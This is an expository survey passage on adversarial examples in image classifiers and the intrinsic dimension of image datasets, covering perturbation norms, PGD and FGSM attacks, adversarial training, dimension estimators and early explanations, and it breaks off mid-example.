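# Intrinsic dimension of image data and adversarial vulnerability: why small perturbations fool classifiers

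## Images as points in a high-dimensional space, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, although a person would not. The best-known cases are photographs, such as a picture of a cat that a neural network labels as guacamole after a change too small to notice. Researchers have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. One line of explanation, based on geometry, starts from the observation that photographs occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and that a classifier learns only from that part.

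### Images as points, classifiers as divisions of space

A digital image is a list of numbers. MNIST, an old test collection of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is 784 brightness values. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, trucks and frogs. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, are usually given to a classifier in colour at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1.

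Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. An image with D values is likewise a point in D-dimensional space, and D is called the ambient dimension. Since every value lies between 0 and 1, the possible images of one format fill a D-dimensional cube. At CIFAR-10's size, the cube contains 256 to the power 3,072 images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Almost all of these images look like television static.

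A classifier gives an answer for every point of this cube, including points that look like static. Its answers divide the cube into regions, one for each class, though a region may be in several pieces. The surfaces between the regions are called decision boundaries. They have D − 1 dimensions, just as the line that divides a two-dimensional sheet of paper has one. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to lower its loss, a score that is high when its answers on the training images are wrong. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) point out in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that people judge the boundary only by how it sorts natural images, although it runs through the whole cube.

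### The data manifold

Natural images are rare in the cube because their pixel values depend on one another. When a lamp moves around a cup, thousands of pixel values change, but the lamp's position accounts for all the changes. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, give pictures of an object under varying light as an example of such low-dimensional structure, which they attribute to constraints from physical laws.

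The manifold hypothesis generalises this. A manifold is a set that looks flat in any small enough patch, as the surface of the Earth does to someone standing on it. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) states the hypothesis in its simplest form, that data of interest lie on an unknown manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it. For images the manifold has to be curved. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) explains that averaging two photographs pixel by pixel produces a double exposure, which is not a natural image. If the manifold were flat and extended without gaps, the midpoint between two natural images would also be a natural image.

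The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and stay on the manifold. The dimension gap, g = D − d, is the number of independent directions that leave it. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) lists estimates of d for CIFAR-10 that range from 9 to about 32 depending on the method, so the gap is above 3,000 by every estimate.

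Suppose that all natural images lie on a wavy line drawn across a sheet of paper. Then D is 2, d is 1 and g is 1. From any point on the line, one can move along it, in the tangent direction, or at right angles to it, in the normal direction. Some stretches of the line are red, for cats, and others are blue, for dogs. A classifier's boundaries must cross the line where the colour changes. Infinitely many boundaries do this equally well, and they can differ in any way away from the line because there are no training images there.

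The same picture holds in more dimensions, with d tangent directions at each point and g normal directions, each perpendicular to every tangent direction. If d is 30 for CIFAR-10, then g is 3,042, and a change in a random direction has on average only 30/3,072 of its squared length, about 1 percent, along the manifold.

The manifold hypothesis is an idealisation, because camera noise alone puts real photographs near a manifold rather than exactly on it, and there may be more than one manifold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews evidence from Brown and colleagues (2023) that images of one class lie on a connected piece, that different classes lie on pieces disconnected from each other, and that intrinsic dimension varies between classes. If the pieces are disconnected, a decision boundary can in principle pass between two classes without touching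 a natural image of either.

### How small a small change is

An image x has a correct class y, and a perturbation δ is the list of amounts added to the values of x. The perturbed image x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it to a class other than y and the size of δ is at most some limit ε. The limit replaces the condition that a person would not be fooled, which nobody can write as a formula. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses limits that the field had already chosen so that the true class should stay the same. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255 per value, so each of an image's 3,072 values may change by at most eight brightness steps, about 3 percent of the full range. On ImageNet it is 4/255.

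A limit of this kind applies to the L-infinity size, the largest change to any single value. Other work uses the L2 size, the ordinary Euclidean length of δ: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root. A third measure, mean squared error, divides the sum of squares by D and takes no root. So the squared L2 size is always D times the mean squared error, and for any perturbation at all

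L-infinity size ≤ L2 size ≤ √D × L-infinity size.

The right-hand side is an equality when every value changes by the same amount. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a mean squared error of (8/255)², or about 0.00098, and an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. That length exceeds RobustBench's L2 limit for CIFAR-10, which is 0.5, or only 2.3 brightness steps per value if the change is even. The same L2 limit allows a change of 127 steps in a single value, which exceeds the 8/255 limit, so each limit allows some changes that the other excludes.

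| Image format | D | L2 length of 8/255 in every value | Steps per value if L2 length 0.5 is spread evenly | Typical distance between two random points of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.88 | 4.6 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 2.3 | 22.6 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.33 | 158 |

The last column uses a formula from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026): two points drawn at random from the cube have an expected squared distance of D/6. Both this distance and the L2 length of a fixed change per value grow as the square root of D, so the 8/255 change is about a thirteenth of the distance in every row. By contrast, a fixed L2 length shrinks relative to the cube as D grows. At ImageNet's size, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over all values alters each one by less than the smallest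 brightness step an image file can store.

Replacing each pixel in the CIFAR-10 images with a block of four identical pixels raises D from 3,072 to 12,288. This adds no new content, so the intrinsic dimension of the collection stays the same and the gap between it and D widens by the full increase. Enlarging a perturbation in the same way doubles its L2 length but leaves its L-infinity size and mean squared error unchanged. Under a theorem that some fixed L2 length is enough to fool a classifier in any dimension, the change per pixel therefore shrinks as D grows. If the necessary L2 length instead grows as √D, the perturbation stays equally visible. Results about dimension and robustness can look contradictory when they differ only in how L2 length scales with D.

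### Attacks, adversarial training and robust accuracy

To find adversarial examples one searches for them. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which assumes full knowledge of the network. It computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each input value, moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and then returns the result to the nearest point of the allowed set. Then it repeats. In symbols, one round is

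x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size and Π is the return to the allowed set. For an L-infinity limit the return is just clipping: any value that has drifted more than 8/255 from the original goes back to 8/255. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The losses it reached lay close together without outliers, which is the main ground for thinking that other attacks based on gradients would not do much better.

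Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence. Each training step attacks the current network, then adjusts it to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as finding the network parameters that minimise the average, over images, of the largest loss any allowed perturbation can cause. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46 percent accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their MNIST network kept more than 89 percent.

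These percentages estimate robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Checking every perturbation is computationally infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it, and several defences have looked strong only because the attacks on them were weak. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each applied only to images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified.

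### Two meanings of "off-manifold"

Much of the literature describes adversarial examples as off-manifold, but the term has two meanings. It can refer to the position of the perturbed image, which no longer lies on the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) use this meaning in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* and measure the distance from a perturbed image to the nearest point of the manifold. The term can also refer to the direction of the perturbation, which is at right angles to the manifold. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) use this second meaning in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They explain that errors in such directions are especially unwelcome because, if the data lie on a flat subspace, a step at right angles to it brings an image no closer to any other class. By Pythagoras, an image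 at distance 10 from its nearest neighbour in another class is at distance 10.15 after a perpendicular step of length 1.74.

The two uses often agree. Stutz and colleagues built a set of synthetic letters whose manifold they knew exactly, and found that the nearest manifold point to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. But the two uses can disagree. On a curved manifold, even a tangent step ends slightly off the manifold. For example, a tangent step of 0.1 from a circle of radius 1 ends about 0.005 outside the circle. And where a manifold bends back on itself like a horseshoe, a long enough step in the normal direction can land on the other arm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, exclude that case by considering only perturbations below a size that depends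 on the manifold's shape.

The two meanings can differ as much as possible even for small perturbations, as Zhang and colleagues proved with a two-dimensional example. Suppose all the data lie on a line segment of length 1 and belong to one class, and perturbations are limited to 0.1. The decision boundary runs high above the segment, except at 100 narrow, evenly spaced dips that reach down to a height of 0.05. Together the dips cover 1 percent of the segment. Moving an image along the segment never produces an error, and moving it straight up produces one for only 1 percent of images. But every image is within a horizontal distance of about 0.01 from a dip, so a slanted step of slightly over 0.05 can cause any of them to be misclassified. With more and narrower dips, the share of images vulnerable to a perpendicular step falls towards zero, while the share vulnerable to some step within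 the limit stays at 100 percent. Evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold therefore doesn't establish that perpendicular directions cause the errors, and a defence tested only against perpendicular steps could still fail against nearly all adversarial examples.

### High accuracy with errors close by

A network can classify most images correctly and still make errors very close to every one of them. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78 percent of unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero. A standard ImageNet network in the same study has 76.52 percent accuracy on unaltered images and also has a robust accuracy of zero. In a drawing on paper, one would instead expect a classifier that is wrong about one image in twenty to be wrong in a few patches, far from most images.

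Adversarial training has reduced the problem, but it makes models less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model with perturbations of up to 8/255 reaches 93.6 percent accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28 percent under attack, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5 percent on unaltered images. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why the ordinary network is right about nearly 95 percent of photographs that were not in its training set, and why changing each pixel by at most eight brightness steps can make it wrong about every one of them.

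## How many dimensions natural images have

### From assumption to test

The estimates of d for CIFAR-10 come from methods that assume a manifold exists and then count its dimensions. Researchers relied on the manifold hypothesis long before they could measure photographs in this way. *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (2025) reports that many of them tried to validate the hypothesis in the late 1990s and early 2000s by characterising image manifolds. For pictures of a single object, one can count the dimensions by hand. Turning the object in space adds three, and moving a light source adds two. Carlsson and colleagues found in 2008 that patches of 3 by 3 pixels from photographs concentrate around a two-dimensional manifold, according to *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024).

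We don't have a list of the factors that produced a whole photograph, so we have to test from the images alone whether there is a manifold. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* gives an algorithm for this. The user specifies a tolerated error and a manifold's dimension, volume and reach. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, define the reach as the largest radius such that every point closer than this to the manifold has only one nearest point on it. The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply or if parts that are far apart along it nearly touch. Given enough samples, the algorithm distinguishes with high probability between data that lie near some manifold roughly matching these specifications and data that do not.

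Nobody knows the volume or reach of a manifold of photographs, so a negative answer might only mean that the user chose the wrong values. The number of samples is a bigger obstacle. Koulakis and Seibold cite a theorem by Genovese and colleagues on the related task of reconstructing a manifold from n noisy samples. Even for the best possible method, the worst-case error shrinks only about as fast as n^(−2/(2+d)), where d is the intrinsic dimension. This rate does not depend on the ambient dimension. Halving the error takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as many images, or 8 times as many if d is 4 and 65,536 times if d is 30. To compare the theory with practice, Koulakis and Seibold built image sets in which simple shapes or photographed objects turn, shift and change size in known steps. These sets have an ambient dimension of 4,096 but an intrinsic dimension of 3 or 4.

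### Counting dimensions from neighbouring images

Estimators of intrinsic dimension assume that the data lie on a manifold, without testing this. They use the fact that a manifold looks like flat d-dimensional space from close up.

Local principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from 1971, estimates the dimension d of the data around an image by finding the directions in which the data extend. The method takes the image and its nearest neighbours, subtracts their average, and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are the variances along perpendicular directions. If the data are locally flat, exactly d eigenvalues are above zero. Curvature and noise make the others slightly positive, so the user has to choose a cut-off and count the eigenvalues above it. For points that reach 0.1 to either side along a circle of radius 1, the variance across the circle is about 1/1,500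 of the variance along it, and the count is clearly 1. Over the whole circle the two variances are equal and the count is 2. The neighbourhood therefore has to be small, but it also has to contain more than d images, because N points span at most N − 1 dimensions.

The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of a whole data set also give the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance spreads over straight directions, and it equals n when n eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero. It can be far from the intrinsic dimension. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, tried several estimators on the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t). The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, because the single number t determines every point. Its participation ratio is 100,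 because over a full cycle its hundred coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The participation ratio can also be too low. A ten-dimensional cloud with variance 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the other nine has a participation ratio of 1.2. For images, the likely error is overestimation. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) notes that the number of straight directions can be as large as the ambient dimension when the factors behind the data are highly entangled.

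Other methods use only distances. If images spread evenly over a flat patch, the number of them within distance r of a given image grows as r^d. Let T₁ and T₂ be the distances to its first and second nearest neighbours, and let m = T₂/T₁. Given T₂, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T₂, so it lies within T₂/x with probability (1/x)^d. This happens exactly when m is at least x, and therefore

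P(m ≤ x) = 1 − x^(−d).

So ln m has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues published in 2017, fits d to the observed values of m. Its simplest form estimates d as 1 divided by the average of ln m over all images, so an average of 0.04 gives d = 25. The second neighbour is typically only about 4 percent farther away than the first in 25 dimensions, and about 1 percent farther in 100.

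The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, uses k neighbours. By the same argument, the k − 1 logarithms ln(T_k/T_j) have an average of 1/d, which gives

estimate at x = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(T_k/T_j) ]^(−1), with j running from 1 to k − 1.

With k = 2, this is TwoNN. The estimate from one image is very noisy, so the estimates need to be averaged over the data set. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) average the inverses of the estimates over all images and then invert the result, following a correction by MacKay and Ghahramani. A larger k reduces the noise but brings in more distant images, for which the assumption of a flat and evenly filled patch is less accurate.

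### Estimates for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Pope and colleagues applied the MLE to seven image collections and found that each had a dimension far below its number of pixel values. Their estimates for ImageNet ranged from 26 to 43. They also tried TwoNN, which measures distances along chains of neighbouring images, and GeoMLE, a variant of the MLE that tries to correct for curvature and uneven density. Haldar and colleagues used local PCA, the MLE and TwoNN. Their ImageNet images showed only dogs and churches, and the table gives the values at 320 by 320 pixels.

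| Method | Work | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, k = 3 | Pope and colleagues | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| MLE, k = 20 | Pope and colleagues | 13 | 26 | 43 |
| MLE, k = 5 | Haldar and colleagues | 13.36 | 27.66 | 22.75 |
| TwoNN | Pope and colleagues | 15 | 11 | – |
| TwoNN | Haldar and colleagues | 14.90 | 31.65 | 31.27 |
| Local PCA | Haldar and colleagues | 38 | 9 | 12 |
| GeoMLE | Pope and colleagues | 25 | 96 | – |
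| Distances along chains | Pope and colleagues | 7 | 7 | – |

Even the ranking of the collections depends on the method. Local PCA gives a much higher dimension for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, while the MLE gives a much lower one. The two TwoNN values for CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of almost three, so implementation details probably matter too.

Some of the spread in the estimates may be an artefact of the formula. The MLE values of Pope and colleagues roughly double between k = 3 and k = 20. They attribute the rise to a known upward bias at large k, but multiplying their values by (k − 1)/(k − 2) removes nearly all of it. For CIFAR-10, the values 13, 21, 25 and 26 at k = 3, 5, 10 and 20 become 26, 28, 28 and 27, close to the 27.66 of Haldar and colleagues. Dividing each sum of logarithms by k − 2 instead of k − 1 would produce such a rise. The same adjustment gives about 14 dimensions for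 MNIST and between 45 and 52 for ImageNet.

The estimates hardly depend on resolution. Haldar and colleagues shrank their dog and church photographs from 320 pixels a side to 128 and to 64, which cut the ambient dimension from 307,200 to 12,288. The MLE fell only from 22.75 to 20.88, TwoNN fell from 31.27 to 28.93, and local PCA stayed at 12. By these estimates, the gap between D and d is about 25 times as large at the highest resolution as at the lowest. However, a method that uses distances to neighbours could miss dimensions that consist of fine detail, because the distance between two different photographs depends mostly on their coarse layout and colour, which resizing preserves.

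### Why the estimates are probably too low

Pope and colleagues tested the MLE on pictures whose dimension they could limit. BigGAN, a neural network trained on ImageNet, turns a list of 128 random numbers into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels. If all but ten of the numbers are fixed at zero, the pictures have at most ten dimensions, because the network cannot add any. For such pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, the estimates settled near 10.

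The method did much worse with more free numbers. With 10,000 basenji pictures and k = 10, the estimate was 27 for 32 free numbers and 32 for both 64 and 128. The true dimension may be somewhat lower than the number of free numbers, since some may have little visible effect. Even so, an estimate near 30 from a sample this size could come from data with 32 dimensions or many more. Pope and colleagues saw a larger shortfall when they added random noise in 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10. The noise raises the true dimension to at least 2,560, but the estimates were between 136 and 197.

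The estimates come out too low because there are too few images. In d dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2^d times as many images, or about a billion times as many if d is 30. Even a 16-dimensional cube has 65,536 corners, more than the number of training images in CIFAR-10, which is 50,000. An image's nearest neighbours are therefore far away, and a ball large enough to contain them extends beyond the edge of the data. As the ball's radius r increases, the number of images inside it then grows more slowly than r^d, which lowers the estimate.

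*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* disputes the common view that these estimates are lower bounds that are still good for comparisons. It confirms that the shortfall of TwoNN and the MLE grows drastically with the true dimension. It also examines images as they pass through trained networks. Each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so it cannot increase the dimension of its input. But TwoNN estimates usually rise over the early layers, so something other than the dimension must be raising them. The rise and later fall closely match a measure of how evenly variance spreads over straight directions, which the participation ratio also measures. The argument concerns images inside networks, not raw pixels, but it weakens any claim that a higher estimate means a higher dimension, such as the claim that ImageNet has more dimensions than CIFAR-10.

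Other evidence for low-dimensional structure does not depend on an estimator. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. When the pictures had more free numbers, the classifiers needed more training images to reach the same error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side had little or no effect. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) describes direct estimation for natural images as difficult, and uses the same kind of generated pictures to train image generators. The generators' output was consistently better when the training pictures had 10 free numbers than when they had 100.

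These experiments used artificial pictures, but *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) reports a related result for real ones. Its generator, which works on patches of 768 values, performed well when the network predicted the clean image and failed when it predicted a noisy quantity that varies in all 768 dimensions. This suggests that clean patches have fewer than 768 dimensions, but doesn't show how many fewer.

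### Scale, noise and several manifolds

The dimension of a set can depend on the scale at which it is measured. In an example from *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024), the surface of a doughnut is two-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional ring from far away. Photographs gain dimensions at very small scales, because camera noise adds variation in every pixel. According to *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026), results for exact manifolds should carry over to real images only at noise levels well above the thickness of the layer that these images occupy. An estimate of d therefore applies at a particular scale. For TwoNN and the MLE, that scale is the distance between neighbouring photographs, which is usually much larger than an adversarial perturbation.

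*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that different classes lie on separate manifolds, each with its own dimension. A single connected manifold would have the same dimension everywhere, but a handwritten 8 can plausibly vary in more ways than a 1. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) credits Lerman and collaborators with the earlier observation that real data are more likely to fit a set of manifolds than a single one.

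To test whether the pieces are separate, Brown and colleagues used generators that turn random noise into images through a continuous function. They proved that such a generator can only produce a connected set. If the classes are disconnected, a separate generator for each class should do better than one generator for all of them, even with the same total computing budget. They measured how far generated images differ from real ones using FID, where lower is better. Separate generators for each class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10, while splitting the images at random made it worse on both. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, the random split scored better than the split by class. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did much worse than a single one, perhaps because each of the 100 classes had too few images. The evidence is indirect, since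 a single class may be easier to learn even if it is connected to the others.

Intrinsic dimension also varies between classes. Brown and colleagues applied the MLE to each class separately and found a wide range of values in every collection except SVHN. Haldar and colleagues' estimates range from 9.65 for the digit 1 to 15.65 for the digit 8, and from 18.34 to 24.42 across the classes of CIFAR-10. Each estimate uses about a tenth of the images, so the shortage of samples is worse than for the whole collection. These differences hardly affect the dimension gap, since adding or removing six dimensions changes a gap of about 3,050 by 0.2 percent.

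*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* points out that distant parts of an image may be almost independent, and that the manifold hypothesis fails for independent variables. It suggests modelling images as a Markov random field, in which nearby pixels depend on each other directly but distant ones need not. If the left and right halves of a picture each have 30 dimensions and are independent, the whole picture has 60. The dimension would then grow with the amount of content in a scene, and in photographs of large scenes it could reach levels at which neighbour-based methods fail.

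### Estimates from diffusion models

A method introduced by Stanczuk and colleagues in 2022 estimates dimension without requiring close neighbours. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. In doing so, the model learns the score, the direction in which the probability density of noisy images rises fastest. The researchers proved that near a manifold and with little noise, the score points straight back at the manifold, in a normal direction. Their method adds slight noise to an image many times, collects the score at each noisy copy, and counts the independent directions the scores span. This count estimates the dimension gap g, and subtracting it from D gives an estimate of d. In a space of 100 dimensions, the method gave 11 and 51 for spheres of dimension 10 and 50, and correctly gave 1 for the sine curve.

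On MNIST, diffusion models give far higher estimates of intrinsic dimension than older methods. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while the maximum likelihood estimates of Haldar and colleagues are 9.65 and 12.79.

Kamkari and colleagues use a diffusion model in a different way. Suppose one blurs the distribution of images with random noise of standard deviation σ. The noise spreads the probability out in each of the g normal directions, so for small σ the density at an image on the manifold is proportional to σ^(−g). In logarithms,

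ln(density) ≈ (d − D) · ln σ + constant,

and the slope of this line gives d. Their estimator, FLIPD, computes the slope from a single trained model. On artificial data with 900 dimensions in a space of 1,000, its average error was 12.8, compared with 219 for local PCA. It gave averages of about 130 for MNIST and about 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing.

With d at 130, the gap for MNIST is 654 instead of about 770, so 83 percent of directions leave the manifold instead of 98 percent. For CIFAR-10, even a tenfold increase in d from 30 to 300 would leave a gap of 2,772, or 90 percent of directions. Most directions therefore leave the manifold despite the uncertainty about d, which is enough for some explanations of adversarial examples. But the uncertainty is too large for an explanation that depends on how many images it takes to cover the manifold, because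 that number grows exponentially with d.

The higher figures are uncertain too. When Kamkari and colleagues tested an adapted version of Stanczuk and colleagues' method on artificial data, the estimates were almost equal to the ambient dimension. FLIPD did better on these data, but its results on photographs depend strongly on the type of network. The figures for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST come from a simple, fully connected network. With the type of network that generates better pictures, choosing the noise level automatically no longer gave sensible estimates. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) also chooses a noise level. It counts the directions of change that survive when a diffusion model removes noise, and uses the noise level at which this count is lowest. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) replaces the count of score directions with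 a smoother quantity, the stable rank, because training and estimation may be unstable.

FLIPD is more dependable for ranking images by complexity. Within each of four collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.88 with the size of the image's losslessly compressed PNG file. The correlations for two older estimators were below 0.45. Images with a lot of fine texture have large PNG files, so the diffusion-based estimates probably include detail that barely affects the distance between two photographs. This may partly explain why they are so much higher.

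## The first explanations, 2013 to 2016

### The discovery and the picture of rare pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that imperceptible changes to an image can fool deep networks, and they coined the term "adversarial example". For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the shortest perturbation r, in L2 length, that makes the network assign l to x + r. An exact search is too hard, so they minimised

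c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The first term favours small perturbations, and the second is low when the network gives the wrong label. They adjusted c to find the smallest perturbation that still worked.

The search succeeded on every image and network tested. For AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065, or less than two brightness steps per value. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51 percent, even though it makes the digits hardly readable.

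Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets of extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but that these pockets are so densely distributed that there is one near every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from a line is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a classifier that sorts numbers by sign but gives every rational number the wrong label. It makes no errors on randomly drawn numbers, but an arbitrarily small change to any of them can fool it. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

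Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can enlarge a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers multiply to about 790,000. They pointed out that large bounds allow adversarial examples but do not prove that any exist. They also found adversarial examples for linear classifiers, which is a problem for the pocket picture because the boundaries of linear classifiers are flat and have no pockets.

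### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum w·x with a threshold. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this is enough to produce adversarial examples when there are many pixels. A perturbation η changes the sum by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most effective choice is to add ε where the weight is positive and subtract ε where it is negative. Then

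w·η = ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_D|) = ε · m · D,

where m is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is ε however many pixels there are, but its effect on the sum grows in proportion to D. For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8/255, the sum changes by about 96m. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical effect is ε · m · √D, or only 1.7m.

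Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close to it, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. An attack designed for a linear classifier should then also fool a network. Their fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear around the image and takes a single step,

x_new = x + ε · sign(∇L).

PGD repeats smaller steps of this kind. On MNIST with ε at 0.25, a single step raised a linear classifier's error rate to 99.9 percent. A deep network misclassified 89.4 percent of the images altered to fool it, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their explanation.

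They also moved outwards from an image in the direction of the step. The network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide, continuous range of ε. The network was right only in a thin layer around the data.

### Perfect accuracy with a tilted boundary

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) attributed adversarial vulnerability to classifiers not being flexible enough. In their example, each image contains one bright line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a if the line is vertical and darker by a if it is horizontal. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up all D pixels, but each image is only √D · a from the boundary, and no other linear classifier with perfect accuracy has a larger average distance between the images and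 its boundary. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, they found a quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a clearly visible change.

Tanay and Griffin accepted that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity and high dimension are enough to explain them. The effect of the perturbation grows with D, but the original sum w·x can grow at the same rate, leaving their ratio unchanged. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 by 28 pixels and then at 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 percent. Fooling them on 99 percent of test images took a perturbation of L2 length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The larger images were interpolated copies with a little added noise, so the experiment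 did not test images with more content.

They also constructed a classification problem with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. The smallest change that alters its classification turns the whole right half grey, changing 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each.

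Their own explanation is that a boundary can separate the classes correctly where it crosses the data and still lie close to the data elsewhere. For linear classifiers, they measured the boundary's tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average image. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data do not vary changes no labels, and few change if the data vary only a little. In one of their examples, the data are normally distributed, and their variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2 percent of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image.

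Tanay and Griffin attributed strong tilting to overfitting, in which a classifier fits chance features of its training set. They replaced 5 percent of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below 2.5 percent error on new images. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, the tilt angle was about 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, the angle rose to 87 degrees, and barely visible perturbations were enough to fool it. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the angle from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation, and weakening it further moved the weights increasingly into directions of low variance.

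But the boundary never tilted along directions in which the digits did not vary, because there was no variation to overfit. So overfitting can explain errors in directions where the data vary slightly, but not in directions that point off a manifold on which the data lie exactly. Tanay and Griffin also had no direct evidence about deep networks, and only conjectured that a non-linear version of tilting affects them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

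### A worked example

The sum described by Goodfellow and colleagues and the tilt described by Tanay and Griffin both appear in a very simple case. Suppose that one class sits at +1 on the first axis and the other at −1, and that all other coordinates are zero. A linear classifier computes

f(x) = x₁ + s · (x₂ + … + x_D)

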